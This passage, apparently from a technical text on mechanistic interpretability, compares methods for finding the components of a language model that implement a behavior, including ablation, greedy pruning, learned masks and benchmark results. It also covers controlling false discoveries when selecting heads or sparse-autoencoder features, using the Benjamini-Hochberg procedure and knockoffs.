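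That result supports a claim about the group but not about each member. One or two of the heads might be unnecessary, and finding out would require ablating smaller subsets. A group defined by co-activation can also include components that activate alongside the important ones without contributing to the behavior, so a claim about a larger group is less specific about which components implement the behavior.

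Intervening on single components avoids losing either precision or detail, but the score applies only to the chosen replacement value. If components normally vary together, patching them as a group from the same prompt at least keeps their values consistent with each other. Repeating the test with other replacement prompts shows whether the result depends on an unusual combination of values. Intervention also takes more computation than observational scores, which can all come from the same recorded activations.

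A common compromise is to shortlist components by their observational scores and then intervene on them. *CorrSteer* (2025) does this with SAE features, choosing candidates whose activations correlate with correct answers and then testing whether steering with them improves performance. Intervening can remove proxies from the shortlist, but it can't recover a hidden component that isn't on it. Intervening on a random sample of low-scoring components as well gives a rough estimate of how many the shortlist missed.

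## Methods that score components jointly, and what they cost

Ablating a sample of low-scoring components can show that a shortlist is incomplete, but finding the missing components usually means testing several at once. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) subsets. At 1,000 ablations per second, testing every pair on one prompt would take about 10 seconds, every triple about 8 minutes, and every subset far longer than the age of the universe.

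Connections between components are even harder to test jointly. The same model has 32,491 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately, which makes about 528 million pairs. Every practical method therefore tests only some combinations and relies on assumptions about the rest.

### A small factorial experiment

Suppose components A and B back each other up, so that the model scores 2 points if at least one of them is active. A third component, C, adds 1 point independently. The table gives the score for all eight combinations.

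| | A and B kept | A removed | B removed | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C kept | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C removed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Removing one component at a time from the intact model gives effects of 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so only C seems to matter. A factorial experiment runs all eight combinations and averages each component's effect over the states of the other two. Removing A has no effect while B is present but lowers the score by 2 points once B is gone, so A's average effect is 1. B and C also average 1, and the interaction between A and B is +2.

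The factorial experiment also estimates effects more precisely with the same number of runs. Suppose each run uses a fresh sample of prompts, so its score has some random error. If eight runs are split evenly among the intact model and three single ablations, every effect compares two runs with two. In the factorial experiment, every effect compares four runs with four, which halves the variance of the estimate.

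Testing fewer combinations can reintroduce the problem. If the researcher keeps only the four runs that remove an even number of components, the scores are 3, 1, 2 and 2. The average is 2 with C and 2 without it, so C appears useless. In these four runs, C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both missing, so its effect can't be separated from the interaction between A and B. Any method that tests only some of the combinations will be unable to separate some effects, unless the researcher knows which interactions are zero.

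### Random ablations and regression

When a model has thousands of components, a researcher can test a random sample of combinations. Shah and colleagues did this in the experiments described earlier, using a method they call component attribution via regression. They removed a fixed share of the components at random each time and fitted a regression to the results. They used 50,000 random ablations for a model with 2,306 components, 100,000 for one with 22,720, and 200,000 for one with 82,944. That is between 2 and 22 runs per component, compared with one for single ablation.

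Random removal solves the correlation problem from the previous section. A random draw decides which heads are removed, so whether one head is removed is nearly independent of whether another is, even if the two are always active together on natural text.

The price is that each coefficient averages over contexts. If every component is missing with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the expected damage from removing A is

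*D*(A) + *q* × (sum of A's pair interactions) + *q*² × (sum of its three-way interactions) + …

In the OR toy model this equals *q*, and in the AND toy it equals 1 − *q*. When *q* is 5%, A scores 0.05 in the OR toy and 0.95 in the AND toy, so the method hides backups almost as much as noising does. When *q* is 50%, both scores are 0.5. A higher removal rate exposes more backups, but a model that has lost half its heads may no longer do the task. Because the scores depend on the removal rate, it should be reported with them.

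Detecting interactions takes more runs than detecting single effects because the components are rarely missing together. In the experiment with 100,000 runs, which removed 5% of components at a time, any pair was missing together in about 250 runs and any triple in about 12. To estimate a pair interaction as precisely as a single effect, a researcher needs 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) times as many runs, which is 4 times as many at a removal rate of 50% and 21 times as many at 5%. A three-way interaction takes 16 times as many runs at 50% and 443 times as many at 5%.

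The number of coefficients also grows. Fitting every pair interaction among 144 heads by ordinary regression takes more than 10,000 distinct ablations. A penalized method such as the lasso can work with fewer, but only if most interactions are close to zero.

### Shapley sampling

To estimate Shapley values, a researcher shuffles the components, ablates them one after another until none are left, and credits each with the drop in score that its removal causes. A component's average credit over many random orders approaches its Shapley value. With 144 heads, one order takes 144 ablations and 1,000 orders take 144,000. In the toy OR example, A's drop is 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so the standard error of A's estimate after 1,000 orders is about 0.016.

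The individual drops are worth recording along with their average, because their spread shows which components depend on context and recording them requires no extra runs.

The main weakness is that a large share of the tests use a badly damaged model. A head's effect with 130 other heads removed counts as much as its effect with 10 removed.

### Greedy pruning

ACDC, the automated search that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with every edge in place and works backward from the output. It overwrites one edge at a time with its corrupted value and checks how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out. Otherwise, it restores the edge. This takes one forward pass per edge on each batch of prompts.

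That makes it much slower than gradient methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes both, recommends edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) as the default. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients averaged over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

Because ACDC leaves rejected edges out, each test measures an edge's effect given everything removed so far. In the OR toy example, ACDC removes whichever component it tests first, without changing the output, and then keeps the other. It therefore finds a working circuit where a noising threshold would find nothing, but the order of testing decides whether that circuit contains A or B. Small losses can also accumulate, so 1,000 removals whose effects each fall just below the threshold may together change the output a lot.

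Greedy pruning can also stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. One component outputs *x*₂, two output *x*₁, two output the XOR of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and one always outputs 0. The model takes the XOR of all six. The matching pairs cancel, so the answer is *x*₂, and the first component alone would be enough. But removing one member of a pair breaks the answer, because nothing cancels the other. Greedy pruning can remove only the component that outputs 0, so it stops with five components.

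### Learned masks

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) treats the search as an optimization problem. Each edge gets a mask value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its original signal passes. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the model's output close to the original, while a penalty pushes as many masks as possible toward 0. *IBCircuit* (2026) replaces the usual sparsity penalty with one on the information that passes through the circuit.

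The compute required depends on the number of training steps, not directly on the number of components, although the gradients need a lot of memory. The typical failure is that a mask drops one of two redundant components. Suppose the penalty in the OR toy is 1 for losing the behavior, plus 0.1 for each component the mask keeps. The total penalty is 0.2 for keeping both components, 0.1 for keeping one, and 1 for keeping neither. The best mask therefore keeps just one, and since A and B are equally good, the starting values or the random order of the training data determine which.

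*S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, September 2026) uses the mask to classify nodes as well as select them. For each node (an attention head or an MLP neuron), the mask holds the probabilities that it is unimportant, that it passes information along, and that it transforms information. Training first finds nodes that preserve the output and the right answer. It then alternates between that goal and sorting the nodes by how much each changes the similarities between tokens.

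They removed the circuits and judged them by how far accuracy fell. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the two activation patching results for Qwen, which come from one run each.

| Model and task | S3martCirc: nodes | Accuracy drop | Activation patching: nodes | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 76 | 96% | 39 | 71% |
| GPT-2, acronyms | 60 | 98% | 35 | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 35 | 69% | 13 | 59% |
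| Qwen 3 1.7B, IOI | 16 | 100% | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, acronyms | 12 | 100% | 32 | 100% |

S3martCirc did at least as much damage in every row, but its circuits were usually larger, so part of the gap may come from removing more nodes. Removing random sets of similar size did no damage, so size alone can't explain the damage from its circuits. The Llama result also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

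Zheng and colleagues credit the success partly to learning all the masks together, but their other results make that doubtful. Edge pruning and IBCircuit also learn masks together, and removing their circuits left accuracy unchanged. When S3martCirc finished its search for important nodes before sorting them into roles, the accuracy drop on acronyms shrank from 98% to 4%, so the sorting seems to matter a great deal. The comparison also disadvantages the other two methods, because training a mask to preserve a behavior can produce a sufficient set that the rest of the model can replace.

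### Searching for sets whose removal does damage

JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra* in October 2026, reverses the objective and looks for sets that the model can't do without:

1. Give every head the same inclusion score.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the *k* highest heads. Repeat this to get several sets.
3. Patch each set as a whole and measure how far the logit difference falls.
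4. Adjust the inclusion scores to favor heads in the sets that did more damage.
5. Reduce *k* in stages and continue.
6. Rank the heads by the adjustments recorded throughout training.

The large sets used at the start reveal backups. In the OR toy, sets that contain both A and B do damage, so both scores rise, whereas a search limited to single heads would not favor either. The smaller sets used later help separate useful heads from those that happened to appear alongside them. Starting with large sets improved the predicted results on all three models tested, compared with training on single heads throughout.

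JuntaLearner can also hold some later heads at their clean values so that they can't compensate. In the IOI circuit, the name movers as a group had a noising effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. Averaging over random choices of which later heads to hold raised the name movers' effect to 1.16 and lowered the backups' effect to 0.60. However, holding every eligible head fixed made the final circuits worse on GPT-2 small and Llama, so it isn't a reliable default.

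### Grouping heads by their weights

A researcher can also choose which heads to test together without running the model. In August 2026, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the directions that one component writes to in the residual stream match those that a later component reads from. If *W* is the writer's matrix and *R* the reader's, the coupling is

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖),

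where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *C* is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer produces. For random directions in a stream of width *d*, *C*² averages 1/*d*.

Building the whole map for GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds. Wang kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links between heads and used a standard clustering algorithm to split the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads included all five known induction heads. To test this community, Wang gave the model a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better the model predicted the second block than the first.

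| Heads held at their average output | Share of the copying benefit lost |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The 30-head community | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

The other 25 heads therefore have an effect of 33.9 percentage points once the five induction heads are ablated. Wang calls them redundant machinery, but they could also contribute independently. Ablating only the 25 would help distinguish these cases, because removing them would do little damage if they were backups.

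The group is also coarse, since it contains a fifth of the model's heads and some may be irrelevant. Weights show which heads could communicate, and the same channels may serve many tasks, so the map is better for proposing groups than for deciding which heads belong in a circuit.

### Results on public benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses two standards for a correct answer. For ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown, the standard is the full model's behavior, and a lower CMD score means a closer match. For a separate model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, MIB uses AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the CoAx tests but applied to edges.

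*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added new entries to the benchmark. One of the strongest, from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averages three gradient methods with edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG scores. The table compares it with results from *MIB*. In the table, UGS is a learned mask, and MCQA is a multiple-choice task about the colors of objects.

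| Method | How it tests edges | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, MCQA (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | Singly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | Singly | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Singly | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Singly | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
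| UGS | Jointly | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Hybrid ensemble | Both | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Joint methods have no clear advantage here. Exact edge patching even does worse than its approximations on three of the four tests. It was run on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap.

CMD also can't detect a missing backup, because a circuit that contains only one of two interchangeable heads reproduces the behavior perfectly and gets the best possible score. The known-circuit test could penalize the omission only if the researchers built backups into the model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends that kind of test to 16 held-out pairs of models and tasks with known circuits, again using AUROC over edges as its main measure.

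ACDC, which prunes edges greedily, did much better than EAP-IG in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). In the four larger models tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to perform comparably, so testing edges in sequence can matter most when the circuit has to be small.

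Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison for attention heads, covering 15 combinations of models and tasks. They scored circuits on the damage from removing them, on faithfulness, and on task specificity, which is the removal damage minus the average damage to other tasks. Their averages give extra weight to small circuits. Matryoshka Attribution, another learned method, trains by patching everything outside the circuit.

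| Method | How it tests heads | Removal damage | Circuit faithfulness | Task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | Jointly | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising, ranked by signed score | Singly | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Noising, ranked by absolute score | Singly | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | Singly | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | Jointly | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

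JuntaLearner and ordinary signed noising scored almost the same. Whether scores were signed or absolute made a bigger difference, presumably because removing suppressors along with promoters cancels some of the damage. Tuning JuntaLearner for each task raised its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but these scores overstate how well the method works because the best-scoring settings were picked for each measure.

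The case for JuntaLearner is stronger on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the attribution methods on all three measures when results were pooled across tasks. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. On the two smaller models, it was 2 to 8 times slower than exact noising.

Rankings like these also depend on how the researcher averages over circuit sizes. In one example, one ranking of components recovered the behavior with very small circuits, while another recovered none of it until the circuit included about 1% of the components, and then overshot the full model. Both of MIB's measures scored the second ranking higher, but the average that favors small circuits scored the first higher, 0.76 to 0.59.

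### Guarantees and hardness results

Hadad and colleagues prove what different searches can guarantee, given a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful. The last column applies their results to 144 heads.

| Search | Guarantee | Approximate number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | At least one component is necessary | 8 |
| One greedy pass | Visits a circuit with at least one necessary component | 144 |
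| Repeated greedy passes | No single component can be removed | Up to 10,000 |

None of these rules out the XOR example, where components can be removed only in pairs. A single greedy pass does rule it out if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. A component that was necessary when tested then stays necessary as the circuit shrinks, so no group of the remaining components can be removed.

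Suppressors can break this condition. In the earlier toy model with the score 3A − 2AB, A alone passes a test that requires a score of at least 2, but adding B lowers the score to 1. Hadad and colleagues get a monotonic test by requiring the circuit to match the model for every input in a region and for every combination of replacement values those inputs could produce. Checking this requires formal verification software. For a small image classifier, verifying the input requirement alone took about 50 minutes per circuit, while testing sampled inputs took a fraction of a second. Only 46.5% of the circuits found by the faster test met the stricter requirement.

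Even then, the circuit may not be the smallest one. If removing a set of components destroys the behavior, call it a blocking set. With a monotonic test, a circuit must include at least one component from every blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that does so is the smallest circuit. In the OR toy, removing both components destroys the behavior but removing either one alone does not, so the smallest circuit is either A or B. Finding every blocking set of up to three heads in GPT-2 small would take nearly 500,000 tests, and would still miss a blocking set made up of four interchangeable heads.

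A fast method that always finds the smallest circuit is unlikely to exist. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many circuit-finding problems are intractable even for plain multi-layer perceptrons, and that many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. These results rely on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP and apply to the worst case, so a particular circuit in a particular model may still be easy to find. Showing that it is the smallest one requires a separate proof.

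### Choosing a method

The table compares the compute each method needs for 144 heads on one prompt. The regression figure is based on the number of runs per component in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Ablations | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 144 | Heads that the intact model needs |
| Every pair | 10,296 more | Pairs that interact |
| Greedy pruning | 144 | One sufficient set |
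| Random ablation and regression | About 350 to 3,100 | Heads that matter on average at one removal rate |
| Shapley sampling, 1,000 orders | 144,000 | Each head's share of the total |
| Learned mask | Depends on training steps | One sufficient set |
| Grouping by weights | One per group, plus controls | Groups that the model needs |

With about ten candidates, testing every subset is best, since ten candidates require only 1,024 ablations. With a few hundred, single ablations in both directions take little enough compute to do first, and testing every pair is often feasible. With many thousands, gradient methods or learned masks are the practical way to produce a shortlist, which the researcher can then test exactly.

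If compute is limited, regression and Shapley sampling can use a different prompt for each random subset or order. The resulting scores average over prompts as well as contexts, so they don't show how a component's effect varies between prompts.

If redundancy seems likely, one run of greedy pruning or a learned mask isn't enough. Repeating the search with different orders or starting values may produce several circuits that work equally well. The researcher can also exclude the components already found and search again. If a second circuit works, the first was sufficient but not necessary. To find all the contributors, the researcher can combine the components from every run and measure their conditional effects, as in the remove-and-rescore procedure.

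A claim about one sufficient set needs less evidence, but the set may still combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found separately for each task scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task.

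A model can also use different mechanisms for different prompts within a task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. A researcher who suspects several mechanisms can group the prompts by their component scores and search each group separately. The groups are only hypotheses until the researcher has tested each circuit on the other groups' prompts.

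## Controlling false discoveries among selected components

Suppose 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matter for a task and the other 124 don't. A researcher who tests each head at the usual significance level of 0.05 should expect about six of the 124 to pass by chance. If all 20 relevant heads pass too, nearly a quarter of the selected heads are irrelevant. With the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the same procedure could select about 1,600 irrelevant features.

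Backups and dependent components lead researchers to miss parts of a mechanism. False discoveries are the opposite error, and statisticians have good methods for limiting them. However, a list with a low rate of false discoveries can still omit half of the mechanism.

### From effects to p-values

*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a component's effect on a behavior as its average effect over all prompts that represent the behavior. A researcher has only a sample of those prompts, and a p-value measures how easily chance alone could have produced the sample average.

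Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.12 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. The standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so the average lies *z* = 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the true average were zero, a result at least this far from zero in either direction would occur 1.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.016.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws. If the 100 prompts come from five sentence templates, and the head's effect depends mostly on the template, the researcher has closer to five independent observations than 100. Averaging within each template and testing the five averages gives a more accurate p-value for a claim about new templates.

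### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

If a study selects *R* components and *V* of them are false, its false discovery proportion is *V*/*R*, or 0 if it selects nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over repetitions of the whole study. An older standard, the familywise error rate, is the probability of at least one false selection. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), which introduced the procedure below, shows that the two rates are equal when every null hypothesis is true. Otherwise the FDR is smaller, so controlling it instead usually lets a researcher find more real effects.

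The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure for *m* components at level *α* is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*-th p-value the limit *αk*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Select that component and every component with a smaller p-value.

The table shows the BH procedure applied to ten components at level 0.1, along with the limits for two stricter methods. Bonferroni uses *α*/*m* for every component. The Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) method divides each BH limit by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.93 for ten components.

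| Rank | p-value | BH limit | Bonferroni limit | BY limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0239 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0307 |
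| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0341 |

BH selects six components, while Bonferroni and BY select two each. The BH limits rise with rank because a longer list can contain more false selections at the same rate. With a cut-off of 0.06, ten irrelevant components would produce 0.6 false selections on average, which is 10% of a list of six.

BH can select a component whose p-value exceeds its own limit. If the two smallest p-values were both 0.011, the smallest would exceed its limit of 0.01, but BH would still select six components because the sixth-smallest p-value is within its limit, while Bonferroni would select none.

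### Components that share prompts and paths

Bonferroni and BY work however the p-values depend on each other, but BH requires an assumption about that dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that BH controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence, which includes independence. Roughly, a low p-value for an irrelevant component must never make higher p-values more likely for other components.

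Ablation scores are rarely independent. Researchers usually test every head on the same prompts, so an unusual batch can raise or lower many scores at once. Heads also affect the answer through shared later components. If the researcher tests only whether each head helps, and the averages are roughly normal, BH controls the false discovery rate as long as no irrelevant head's average correlates negatively with any other head's. This condition is hard to guarantee in a circuit with suppressors, because their effects can become more negative on the same prompts where promoters' effects become more positive.

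Finding suppressors takes a two-sided test. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH controls the FDR for such tests of normal variables, whatever their correlations. Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* with a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro found, in which BH at level 0.01 has an FDR above 0.0104. Lei (2026) showed in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the worst-case FDR is at least 1.26 times the chosen level when that level is 0.05, and at least 1.21 times when it is 0.10. For one-sided tests with negative correlations, the corresponding figures are 1.62 and 1.52.

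In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) applied the procedure at level 0.1 to 10,000 simulated two-sided tests, with 90% of the null hypotheses true and typical correlations of about 0.1. The average false discovery proportion stayed at about 9%, as it was without correlation, but its standard deviation rose from about 1 percentage point to about 5. The proportion in an individual list was therefore often much higher or lower than the average. Sun's theory assumes that the procedure selects a sizable share of all candidates, so it may not apply to a search for five features among thousands.

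BH is therefore reasonable for a shortlist that the researcher will test again. BY is safer when the researcher reports the list as the finding and has no good argument for positive dependence, although it divides BH's limits by 5.6 for 144 heads and by 11 for 32,768 features. Bonferroni suits a claim that would fail if even one named component were wrong.

### Choosing the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis matters more than the choice between these procedures, because it determines what counts as a false discovery. Researchers could use at least three:

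| Null hypothesis | How to test it | What the selected list can omit |
|---|---|---|
| No average effect in the intact model | Ablate the component alone on many prompts | Backups, and components whose effects cancel across prompts |
| No association with the outcome given all other components | Analyze recorded activations jointly | Near-duplicates, and components that act only through others |
| No effect in any context | Ablate the component after removing various other sets | Components that matter only in contexts the researcher didn't test |

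Most ablation studies test the null hypothesis that ablating a component has no average effect in the intact model. In the earlier toy model with a main component, a perfect backup and an irrelevant component, this hypothesis is true of all three, because ablating any one of them alone changes nothing. Selecting the backup would therefore count as a false discovery, and a procedure that selected nothing would have an FDR of zero. Neither lowering the level from 0.1 to 0.001 nor adding a million prompts would help find the backup.

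Real backups are usually weakly active. Gong and colleagues reduced the outputs of the IOI name movers in steps from full strength to zero and measured the effect of ablating each documented backup at every step. The backups' average effect rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.104, while that of random heads went from −0.004 to −0.023. A researcher who required an effect of at least 0.05 would therefore reject a typical backup in the intact model but accept it once the name movers' outputs had been reduced to zero, even if the FDR were perfectly controlled in both cases.

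The null hypothesis that a component has no effect in any context is closest to what people usually mean when they say the component isn't part of the mechanism. An effect in one context is enough to reject it, but each context tested adds another chance of a false positive. A simple correction is to multiply the component's smallest p-value by the number of contexts. If a head has p-values of 0.4, 0.7, 0.002 and 0.3 in four contexts, its combined p-value is 0.008. The researcher can then apply BH or BY to the combined p-values of all the heads.

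A null hypothesis can also be so unrealistic that rejecting it means little. For the weight-based map of connections, Wang compared each pair of heads' score with the score expected if their weights were randomly oriented. Between 70% and 89% of pairs were at least two standard deviations from that chance level, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the scores followed a normal distribution. This shows that training shaped the weights, which was already known. To find the pairs that stand out, Wang used BH with an empirical null, a chance distribution fitted to the model's own scores.

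### Why almost no effect is exactly zero

The null hypothesis of exactly zero effect has a similar weakness. Nearly every head writes prompt-dependent output to the residual stream, and later layers respond to it, so nearly every head has some effect on the answer. Some effects are exactly zero, such as that of patching a head at a position before the clean and corrupted prompts first differ. But for most components, a test against zero mainly measures whether the researcher used enough prompts to detect the effect.

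Suppose a head's average effect is 0.01, less than 0.3% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI, and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.5. With 100 prompts, *z* is typically about 0.2 and the head looks irrelevant. With 10,000 prompts, *z* is about 2 and the head passes an uncorrected test at 0.05. With a million, *z* is about 20 and the head passes any standard correction for multiple testing. Selecting the head would not be a false discovery, because its average effect is not zero, but with enough prompts the list of selected components would include almost the whole model.

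The remedy is to choose a minimum effect *δ* in advance and test whether the component's effect is larger than that. The test statistic becomes (|average effect| − *δ*) / standard error. The table compares the two tests for *δ* = 0.1:

| Average effect | Prompts | *z* against zero | *z* against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2 | −18 |
| 0.12 | 100 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
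| 0.12 | 10,000 | 24 | 4 |

More prompts now make it easier to exclude the trivial head and confirm the other one. Researchers can set *δ* as a share of the behavior, such as 3% of the clean logit difference, or base it on the effects of components that have no role in the task. Either choice is defensible if they fix *δ* before seeing the scores.

Requiring a minimum effect size as well as statistical significance can greatly reduce the number of components selected. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads in video-generating models that came to focus on a few frames during training. Their four main runs had 448 or 588 heads each. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure alone kept between 226 and 496 heads per run. When they also required a head's concentration score, which runs from 0 to 1, to have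 risen by more than 0.1, between 16 and 75 remained.

Ha and colleagues treat their p-values as a rough screen because their chance model seems to reject too often, and they rely mainly on effect sizes and repetition across runs. Unlike the test above, their rule compares the observed rise with 0.1 without allowing for sampling error. A sharp cut-off can also make the number of selected heads vary widely between runs. Two runs of the largest model that differed only in their random seed kept 75 and 26 heads, largely because many heads were close to the boundary.

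### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are a way to control the FDR when the candidates are correlated and the researcher can only observe them. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the version that researchers have applied to SAE features. The idea is to give each feature a synthetic decoy, called its knockoff, and see whether the real feature predicts the outcome better than the decoy does:

1. Record the activations of *p* features on many inputs, along with an outcome for each input.
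2. Generate a knockoff for every feature without using the outcomes. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
3. Fit one predictive model to all 2*p* variables, and record the size of each coefficient.
4. For each feature *j*, compute *W*ⱼ, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient.
5. Choose the smallest threshold *t* for which (1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) is at most the target level *q*.
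6. Select the features with *W* ≥ *t*.

If a feature has no association with the outcome once the others are known, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a large negative *W* therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have a large positive *W*. A proxy gets little credit, because its knockoff has the same correlations with the features that matter.

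The "1 +" in step 5 sets a minimum list size. At a target of 0.1, the procedure must select either at least ten features or none, so it can't identify a mechanism of five features even when the evidence is overwhelming. It may also leave out both of two features that carry almost the same information, because neither adds much once the other is known.

Knockoffs also work when the predictive model is a neural network, as Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) show in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method selects input variables rather than the parts of a trained model that implement a behavior.

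### 129 features for sentiment

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to features from the fourth layer of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from movie reviews that people had labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, generated knockoffs for them, and predicted the labels with a penalized logistic regression. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the procedure selected 129 features with *W* of at least 0.158. By the formula in step 5, at most 11 features had a *W* of −0.158 or below.

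Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but the result supports a narrower claim.

The outcome was the human label, not the model's own output. A selected feature helps to predict whether a review is positive, but Pythia may not use that feature for anything, just as probes often find information that a model doesn't use. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance. Replacing the labels with the model's own answers would bring the test closer to the model's behavior, and ablating the selected features would test whether they affect that behavior.

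The analysis also adjusts for the 511 other features that Enkhbayar kept, but not for the 32,256 dropped features, so a selected feature could be a proxy for one of those.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution, although SAE activations are typically zero on most inputs and never negative. One of the top three features was active on only 5% of the sentences, and a normally distributed decoy imitates such a feature poorly. Enkhbayar mentions the approximation in the abstract but says in the list of contributions that the method doesn't assume normality. *Panning for Gold* includes simulations with a misspecified distribution, but it describes them as preliminary, and they didn't involve SAE features.

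The suggestion that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives" is also wrong, because the FDR is an average over repetitions and doesn't limit the errors in any one list. A procedure that produced a perfect list nine times out of ten and a completely false one the tenth time would have an FDR of 0.1. Even if all the assumptions hold, the 129 features could include five false ones or 40.

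The procedure also doesn't show that the 383 unselected features are noise, since it limits false selections, not omissions. The reported 5.4-fold gap between the scores of selected and unselected features isn't independent support. Enkhbayar selected the features by those same scores, so there would be a gap even if none of them mattered.

### When the list depends on the analysis

The 129 features come from a single random draw of knockoffs, and another draw could give a different list. *The stable false discovery rate* (Ramdas, 2026) proposes repeating the analysis with different random draws or other reasonable choices, all specified in advance. In each run, the selected features share one unit of credit equally. The researcher averages the credit over runs and, if every run selected at least one feature, rescales it so that the top feature gets 1. The expected share of credit that goes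 to irrelevant features is then the average of the runs' FDRs. Simply reporting how often each feature was selected doesn't have this guarantee, because it gives more weight to runs with long lists.

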